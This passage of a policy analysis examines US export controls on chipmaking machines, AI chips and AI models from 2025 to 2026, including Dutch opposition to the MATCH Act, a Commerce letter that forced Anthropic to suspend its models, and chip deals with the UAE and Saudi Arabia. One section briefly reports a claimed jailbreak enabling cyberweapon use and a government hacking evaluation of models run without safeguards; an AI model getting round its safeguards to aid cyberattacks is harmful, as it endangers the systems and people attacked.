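Dutch ministers had visited Washington twice over the bill by June, when NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as mainly irritated. In July, senators added the bill to their defence package, along with two bills on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

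The Dutch government objected much more strongly in November. The foreign ministry told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill passed, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). Sjoerdsma was working with Brussels because the bill would affect the whole European Union. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) had estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

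On 2 December Prime Minister Rob Jetten, standing beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, called the bill extremely unwise and said that existing agreements were enough. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) predicted that Congress would vote in mid-December, with almost no chance of defeating the proposal while it remained attached to the defence budget. According to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), the Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect. Two days later The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten would also appeal directly to Congress.

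The bill meanwhile gained support in Washington on 3 December, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). But by 8 December the outcome was less certain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) quoted the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego as saying that the bill was too broad and might slip to the next year if Congress could not amend it in time. Gallego still expected enough support to keep restricting exports to China. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said the week before that allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation. Sjoerdsma was on his way to Washington again.

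As in the pipeline dispute of 1982, European governments are objecting together to an American claim of authority over their companies. Two differences now favour Washington. First, ASML depends less on Chinese orders, which are falling from nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 to about a fifth in 2026, while demand for AI chips has brought record sales elsewhere. Second, a statute is harder to withdraw than a presidential order. Reagan dropped the pipeline sanctions within months, but a president could escape the MATCH Act only by persuading Congress or by enforcing it weakly. ChinaTalk expects weak enforcement, with officials probably doing no more than the minimum.

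### Threat, fear and self-interest

The dates suggest that the allies would not have adopted these controls when they did without American pressure. The Netherlands had licensed the sale to SMIC before Washington intervened. Neither ally restricted immersion machines until the United States acted, and the Dutch added the two older models eleven months after BIS claimed authority over them. The machines they chose also closely match the American list, and a government working only from its own assessment would be unlikely to have set the same technical thresholds.

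The Dutch had their own fears about China. In February 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had stolen technical data, and in April the Dutch intelligence service called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security. These worries made it easier for ministers to defend the controls at home, and perhaps to believe in them, but they do not explain the timing. The Dutch also took some risk in accepting the controls, since China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, had warned that China "won't just swallow this".

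Open threats seem to have mattered less in 2019 and 2023 than in 2024, when the choice was increasingly between Dutch control and American control. How much an ally gains by legislating depends on how much freedom it keeps afterwards. Suppose a country's Chinese business is worth 9 units a year, and that under its own law it would refuse the riskiest sales and lose 4. If it does not legislate, Washington will block all 9 with probability p, for an expected loss of 9p. Legislating is then better whenever p is above about 0.44. Under the MATCH Act, the ally's own law would have to block nearly everything, so it would lose about 9 by legislating, and 9p can never exceed that. Lost sales alone would therefore give the ally no reason to comply, however credible the threat. It would comply only if it feared further penalties, such as losing American parts, or placed a high value on issuing the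 refusals itself.

The numbers are invented, but they fit what the Dutch government has done. It accepted a licensing system that let it make its own decisions, and it is resisting one that would dictate them. Its sovereignty argument is therefore more than an excuse to protect ASML's profits, although those profits also depend on the government's freedom to decide.

Japan's position is harder to judge. It had stronger security reasons than the Netherlands to worry about Chinese military power, and it relies on the United States for its defence, so Washington would hardly need to make an explicit threat to influence it. Japan matched the 2022 rules slightly faster than the Dutch did. But it lets Tokyo Electron service Chinese factories, so even a government with these reasons stopped short of controls that would cost its companies more.

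The 2023 and 2024 controls look fairly durable. Jetten's government is telling Congress that the MATCH Act is unnecessary because the Netherlands already controls these machines strictly, and it could not easily relax the controls while making that argument.

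## American licence rules for AI chips and models in 2025 and 2026

The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines limit what Chinese factories can make but do not cover finished chips, which a Chinese company may be able to buy through a middleman in another country or rent from a data centre there. To close those routes, American officials have to supervise buyers in countries with which the United States has no dispute. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the US government tried four times to bring such buyers, or the foreign users of American AI models, under American licences. Companies never had to comply with two of these schemes, another lasted 18 days, and the latest took effect on 19 November 2026.

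### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS argued in the rule that advanced AI could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks, and that every shipment of chips abroad, even to a close ally, carried some risk of theft or diversion. But it also recognised that foreign companies needed large numbers of chips to get the full benefit of AI, and that American developers might need to build data centres abroad. BIS therefore required a licence to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions based on how far it trusted the country and the buyer.

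| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No licence if the buyer certified that it would follow certain rules |
| Arms-embargoed | China (including Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial, as before |
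| All others | Among them India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Gulf states | Licences up to a national cap |

BIS chose the eighteen allies because their governments had measures against diversion and because their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared interests. The list covered ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out the other seventeen, including Poland, Austria and Greece.

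For the countries outside both groups, the cap was 790 million TPP (BIS's measure of computing power) in total from 2025 to 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie converts this into roughly 50,000 high-end chips. BIS would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them above it. It could double the cap for a country whose government promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests. Each buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 chips, without a licence.

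Companies that wanted more could apply to BIS for validation. A company from the United States or an allied country could get a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere, within limits on where it put its chips. An American cloud company with a million chips, for example, would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put no more than 250,000 outside the United States and the eighteen allies, with no more than 70,000 in any one of those other countries.

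Companies from the rest of the world, apart from the arms-embargoed countries, could apply for authorisation one country at a time. The limit for each company in each country began at 633 million TPP, about 40,000 chips, and was to rise to 5,064 million in 2027, or up to 320,000 advanced chips according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS chose these limits to keep the companies about twelve months behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

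Foreign governments had a weak reason to give assurances, because doing so could win their country about 50,000 more chips. A single company that satisfied BIS could eventually install more than six times as many there, and several companies could qualify. Most of the incentive therefore went to data-centre operators.

Those operators would have had to accept considerable American supervision. Several US agencies would review each application, and applicants had to disclose their business with government or military bodies in arms-embargoed countries. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both needed approval. Companies with the worldwide approval had to give BIS 180 days' notice before they shipped chips to a new data centre. Baseline security obligations were to take effect on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced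 semiconductors* (2025). Even buyers in allied countries had to certify that they would not rent out enough computing power for a company from outside those countries to train one of the most advanced models.

The rule also covered models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. BIS added to its control list the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10^26 operations or more, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain, the control did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open one. It did cover some weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so an Indian developer might have needed American permission to send its own model to a data centre in another country.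 Foreigners could still use American models over the internet, because BIS put no new limits on online access.

BIS argued that spreading chips and weights in stages would improve safety by giving people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread around the world. But its conditions were about guarding the chips and weights and knowing who used them, so a data centre could meet all of them and still train a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities.

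On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation" (quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). Morrison Foerster also mention protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Foreign governments may therefore have helped to end the rule, but there is no sign that any of them offered its own controls in exchange or copied the rule into its own law.

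When BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept an exception for companies that make or store chips. It also kept the Diffusion Rule's worldwide extension of the advanced computing foreign direct product rule. BIS gave up the general requirement for a licence but kept its authority over the chips, so it can add a country to the licence list without first extending its jurisdiction.

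### The draft permit scheme of early 2026

The Trump administration had said it would replace the Diffusion Rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that in early March 2026 the Commerce Department had a draft that would have required American permission for virtually all AI chip exports, to any country. Large orders would have depended on assurances from the buyer's government and on matching investment in the United States.

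The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about a week after the first reports. An administration official then described the discussions as preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Other governments had no final text to respond to and too little time to change their laws.

The investment condition changed what the United States asked for in return for chips. The Diffusion Rule offered extra chips to governments that promised to protect them better. The draft's conditions included investment, which a rich country can make without changing its export controls. A buyer that has invested billions may also expect fewer questions afterwards about who uses its chips.

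The withdrawal probably also made states think Washington was less likely to carry out later threats, which lowers p in the condition for compliance given at the start. By mid-March 2026 American officials had abandoned two worldwide licensing schemes in ten months, so a government considering matching controls had good reason to wait. The exchange of chips for controls and investment returned in July 2026, in a rule that covered only the United Arab Emirates.

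### The letter to Anthropic

The next American action restricted models already in use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had held back its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking ability. On 9 June 2026 it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or to release either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

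Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its customers were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Businesses around the world lost access within hours.

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Lawfare, 2026) compares the different accounts that officials and Anthropic gave of the trigger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, that could make a cyberweapon work. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find.

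The letter gave no technical details, so outsiders could not judge between the two accounts. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took Anthropic's side in an open letter. Anthropic also had a poor relationship with the administration after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. This makes it reasonable to suspect a grudge. But two weeks later, at the government's request, another American developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners, so official concern about hacking extended beyond Anthropic.

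The letter also departed from a policy that was ten days old. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. Compliance Week pointed out that the order did not authorise compulsory licensing.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public comment. American officials had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. As legal authority, he cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which the department had apparently never used. He also cited a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence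 services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for fearing that the technology would reach such services. But the law firm found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person.

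The harder question was whether giving foreigners access to Fable counts as an "export". American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, calling this a release is a considerable stretch. BIS itself wrote in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and since 2009 it had told companies in published opinions that giving remote access to software or computing power was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power.

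The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, giving access to it starts to look like handing it over. The essay responds that programmers can also slowly reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable form, yet the regulations expressly allow companies to give that form to foreigners in the United States. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some of the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. That could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

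Controls on the weights would have had a much stronger legal basis, but ordinary users never handle the weights, so the letter's legal basis was weakest for the part that affected foreign customers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the letter annulled. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

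### Exemptions and the models' return

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, which most foreign customers had been using.

Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

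When foreign users regained access, the model had tighter safeguards. In a limited sense, a safety measure that American officials had negotiated with an American company spread to the rest of the world overnight, without the involvement of foreign governments.

### How allies reacted

The shutdown came days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, met at Evian in France. At the meeting, President Macron sought a way around the ban that would give allies access to the most advanced models as trusted partners (Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). Nine days later, Lutnick's exemption went only to American organisations.

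Other Europeans focused on reducing their dependence on the United States. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), published on 15 June, the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, treated the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal and called for more European digital autonomy. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that a German member, Sergey Lagodinsky, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

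The practical question is how good the alternatives are. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, argued that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers, and that the ban had made China's open-weight models more attractive, since no government can suddenly forbid their use (CEPA). A state that runs an open model on its own computers is indeed safe from an American letter. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tried the best of these models, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated attack against a company network that had 32 steps. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the results:

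| | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 (the strongest) |

The test measures only hacking, and the institutes ran the American models without their usual safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. Still, the test gives some idea of A, the value of a state's fallback if Washington cuts it off. The fallback is clearly worse, but it is still useful and is improving.

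Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski do not expect most countries to be able to do the same with frontier AI, because the cost of training the leading models at least doubles every year and two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, keep open models in reserve and pool regional resources. They also discuss a warning from the Peterson Institute for International Economics that ad hoc American controls on models could help China. A country that relies on Chinese open models as insurance against Washington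 is exposed if Beijing restricts the next generation.

No ally is known to have answered the letter with a control of its own, which is unsurprising because Lutnick had not asked for one. European governments lost access, but only Anthropic could restore it. The episode gave them a reason to look for other suppliers but no terms to agree to.

### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

The November 2026 rule dealt with chips again, against the background of the Megaspeed case. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The company also sold computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. This did not in itself break American law, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export.

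On 16 November BIS released an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late on Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

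BIS attached the control to the chips themselves rather than reversing its old position outright, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A seller now needs a licence to ship chips to any country if it knows that the buyer will use them in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. This method is legally sounder than the one in the Anthropic letter because shipping a chip is plainly an export, while answering a question online may not be.

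The number of chips that add up to 12 million TPP depends on how fast they are.

| TPP of each chip | Chips that reach 12 million |
|---|---|
| 4,800 (the bottom of the strictest category) | 2,500 |
| about 16,000 (Nvidia's H200) | about 750 |
| 21,000 (the ceiling for case-by-case review of sales to China) | about 570 |

Dividing 12 million by 16, the length in bits of the numbers that developers commonly use in training, gives 750,000 trillion operations a second. Running continuously at full speed, a cluster with that much computing power would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold, and more than four years to reach the Diffusion Rule's 10^26. Real clusters run well below full speed. A Chinese developer therefore could not train a frontier model on the amount that the rule leaves free, though it could train small models or run existing ones for its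 customers.

This fits BIS's stated aim of making it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let any one buyer outside the arms-embargoed group import more than twice as much every year without a licence, but it would also have set national caps. The November rule has no national caps, but it sets a low limit for one kind of customer wherever the data centre is, and it requires new licences for sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

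BIS tried to block the obvious ways round the threshold. It counts data centres as one if their networks let them share work as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. That would be enough to serve many users, but of little use for training one large model, because chips at different sites could not exchange data quickly. The control also applies if an operator buys chips for local customers and later gives the capacity to a Chinese customer. It covers American chips built into foreign equipment, however small their share of the value.

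Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that don't "face future export restrictions". American officials may have no authority over a contract between a Malaysian operator and its Chinese tenant, but the operator will want new chips in a year or two. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier deals contestable, and advises companies to comment on how the agency adds up the computing power. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

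China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule (EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)). It is too early to know how many operators will drop Chinese customers, apply for licences or separate their sites to stay under the limit.

### Safety conditions and foreign law

Among these schemes, only the terms that Lutnick agreed with Anthropic dealt with how a developer guards its model against misuse. They come close to a safety rule, since they covered finding risks, reporting abuse and preparing for future models. But they bound only one company, and other developers had no published standard showing what would bring a similar letter. The Council on Foreign Relations blames the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials with "ad hoc legal contortions". Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could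 publish the technical features that worry it and put models that have them in a temporary category on its control list. In November BIS instead deleted the list's entry for model weights, along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule, so the list no longer has a category for advanced models.

Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a fair process set out in statute. Other governments could also copy or join such a process, whereas they can hardly adopt a rule that exists only in letters to one company.

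None of the four schemes seems to have changed another country's law. The closest provisions were the Diffusion Rule's larger caps for governments that gave assurances and the similar condition in the March draft, but neither lasted long enough for a government to use it. The November rule applies directly to companies, so it doesn't need foreign legislation to take effect. Operators have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers, and chip sellers have to ask them.

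Relying on companies is difficult because what they say is hard to check. A seller in California learns about the tenants of a data centre near Kuala Lumpur mostly from the operator, who earns money from them. American officials cannot search the building on their own authority. When the Commerce Department wanted to inspect Megaspeed's sites, its agents went with Singapore's police. Singapore also looked into the company for possible false declarations about servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia.

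## Chips in exchange for controls and investment in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies on the Persian Gulf, wants to become a centre for AI and has the money and cheap energy to build large data centres. It also has Dubai, a trading hub that re-exports goods from all over the world, sometimes to Iran. Over almost twenty years, American officials have threatened the UAE with tighter controls, allowed it to buy chips on conditions, and then lifted many of those conditions. The same families have ruled throughout, which makes it easier to see what each approach achieved.

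### The threat of 2007

On 26 February 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave notice that it might create a list of "Destinations of Diversion Concern". Its *Country Group C* (2007) set out the criteria, which included a large transit trade, weak export controls and a government unwilling or unable to help intercept shipments. Exporters to a listed country could expect to need more licences, wait longer for them and have fewer approved.

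BIS named no country in the notice, but Burns (2007), writing on an export law blog, called it "a shot across the bow aimed at the UAE". A few months earlier, Christopher Padilla, the Commerce Department official who signed the notice, had quarrelled publicly with an Emirati undersecretary about shipments from the UAE to Iran.

In March the UAE cabinet approved a draft export-control law, and the economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, held talks in Washington. Padilla then told American officials that the UAE would not be on the list, according to a Financial Times article that Burns quoted. The UAE did not enact the law until later that year, as Federal Law No. 13 of 2007. BIS never put any country on the list.

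The cabinet acted within about five weeks of the notice, which points to American pressure. But officials could hardly have written a whole law in that time, and Security Council Resolution 1540 had required one since 2004. The threat probably sped up a law that the government had been slow to pass, much as the prospect of a meeting with President Obama seems to have done in Malaysia three years later. Burns also wondered, without offering evidence, whether the American change of position had to do with Halliburton, the oil-services company that Vice President Cheney had once run, which had just announced a move to Dubai.

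Washington gave up its best means of influencing how the UAE applied the law by dropping the threat so early. The UAE cabinet did not set up the committee that runs the licensing system until 2009. Judgements of enforcement since then differ sharply. In 2026 BIS called the UAE a regional leader in export controls and noted that an American export control officer works there. A few weeks later Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the country's long history as a leading hub for illegal diversion to the Middle East and China (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Neither is a neutral source, because BIS was justifying a favour to the UAE and Warren was attacking it.

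### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

A more specific allegation concerns G42, the UAE's leading AI company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology, including flight-optimisation software, that China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Middle East Eye. If the report is right, G42 was exporting the kind of technology that the 2007 law was meant to control.

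The next source of pressure was chip supply. In October 2023, BIS began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to the UAE and other countries. In December, G42 announced that it would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers. Confino (2023), in *‘We cannot work with both sides’*, noted that the Biden administration had already flagged the company as a security risk.

G42 then removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, and checked its business partners against American lists of restricted parties. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes these steps as the company's own decisions, though shaped by geopolitics. They went further than any contract required. But G42 had done business with Chinese suppliers for years and broke with them about two months after American officials gained the power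 to refuse it chips.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. They also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is a contract between the two companies, although both governments had a say in the terms. G42 and Microsoft promised to obey American export law, raise their security standards and guard against diversion. Microsoft has said that G42 would also screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities. If G42 breaks its promises, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than the Emirati courts.

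The contract gives Microsoft a strong reason to watch its partner G42, because Microsoft needs American licences to run its data centres abroad. But Microsoft also earns money from G42, and the two companies make up the committee that oversees the agreement. The agreement seems to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings. In September 2024 the US government approved chips for one such facility, with limits on who could use them.

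### The partnership of May 2025

President Trump announced a much larger arrangement, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, during a visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, days after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Its main project is a ten-square-mile data centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. G42 is funding and building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners. According to Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 200 megawatts were due in 2026.

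The planned number of chips was far above what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the country.

| Limit or approval | Advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule cap for the UAE, 2025 to 2027 in total | about 50,000 |
| Preliminary agreement of May 2025, each year | up to 500,000 |
| – for G42 | 100,000 |
| – for American companies' data centres in the UAE | 400,000 |
| Licences for G42, November 2025 | 35,000 |

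Three years at the agreed rate would have brought in 1.5 million chips, thirty times the cap of 50,000. This comparison slightly overstates the increase because the Diffusion Rule let approved companies install chips outside the cap, although the new chips were also faster than those used to calculate it.

In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it built at home, on top of an earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. It also promised to protect American technology from diversion and to "further align their national security regulations with the United States", in the words of the White House, quoted in Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The second promise was the first sign since 2007 that Washington wanted a change in Emirati law. The public announcements did not say which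 regulations the UAE would change or by when.

Chavez reported in October 2025 that negotiators had still not settled the detailed security conditions, which American officials expected to write into the licences. The conditions were likely to ban Chinese technology and staff from the sites and to require audits, access for American inspectors, and logs of how customers used the chips.

### Six months without licences

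The UAE received no chips at first. Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some American officials feared China would gain access to the chips and hesitated to sell directly to a company under Sheikh Tahnoon's control. In October 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let a limited set of companies have Nvidia chips in the UAE, but it reportedly excluded G42. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company could safely house and own the most advanced chips.

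The Commerce Department approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42 in November, about a third of what the company had hoped to receive each year. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), officials reportedly first pressed the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges and then attached strict security and reporting requirements.

The delay seems to have produced more controls than the announcement had. G42 built a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of security and compliance procedures for running American chips, which it says it developed under BIS guidelines and with American approval. In January 2026 the UAE also joined Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the security of technology supplies. After a meeting in March, the State Department praised G42's progress and promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable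 security compliance" (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). The two governments agreed to hold more technical talks on carrying out export controls and investment screening.

None of this required a new Emirati statute. The procedures were G42's, and the requirements behind them were in American licences.

### The rule of July 2026

The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran in February 2026, with the UAE's support. Soon afterwards, Emirati officials approached the White House. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, they pointed to India, which had gained better trade treatment after becoming a major defence partner of the United States. The UAE had received the same title in September 2024.

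On 10 July BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which contains the closest American allies, and removed it from two groups of countries that raise concerns, one about chemical and biological weapons and the other about missiles. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) notes that the UAE is the only member of A:5 outside all the multilateral export-control regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. India joined three of the four regimes before BIS moved it to A:5 in 2018.

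Most countries in Country Group A:5 can buy AI chips without a licence, but BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and exempted only the recipients named in a new annex. The Federal Register printed the annex with the rule in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive goods, including some military items |
|---|---|---|
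| Government agencies and armed forces | No licence | Exempt from individual licences, on conditions |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | Exempt from individual licences, on conditions |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 | No special exemption |
| MGX, an Emirati AI investor | Licence needed, with a favourable review | No special exemption |
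| Everyone else, including state-owned companies | Licence needed | No special exemption |

Nvidia can sell servers to G42 in Abu Dhabi without BIS's permission, but it needs permission to sell the same servers to an Emirati bank or a state-owned oil company. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, which stops G42 from passing the servers on to the bank.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which also normally review export licences, have no stated role in the decision. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the new system leaves no more room for debate within the administration over chips for G42.

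G42 and Core42 lose their exemption in April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not define what becoming an American company means. Emirati officials have reportedly said that American investors will own most of G42. If so, the condition could be the strictest in the rule, since American regulators have far more power over a company based in the United States than over a foreign customer. Changing the registered address while keeping the same people in charge would achieve much less.

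According to the law firm Covington, the exemption does not override older controls based on who uses the chips and for what, including the one on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A supplier also still needs a licence if it knows that someone will use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence.

### Saudi Arabia's terms

Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia wanted chips in bulk, promised investment and bought from China. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs its AI company, Humain, which the state's Public Investment Fund owns. In May 2025 Nvidia announced a first delivery of 18,000 chips to Humain, and Amazon and Humain planned to invest more than $5 billion in a separate site that Amazon would run.

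Chavez found much less formal protection around the Saudi deals. As of October 2025, nobody had announced a company security agreement like the one between Microsoft and G42, or a framework between the US and Saudi governments. Yet in November the Commerce Department approved 35,000 chips for Humain, the same number as for G42. G42 had spent two years removing Chinese equipment and building up its safeguards, while Humain was six months old. The licences probably put similar security conditions on both, so G42's earlier efforts may have helped it to be considered at all, but they did not get it more chips than Humain.

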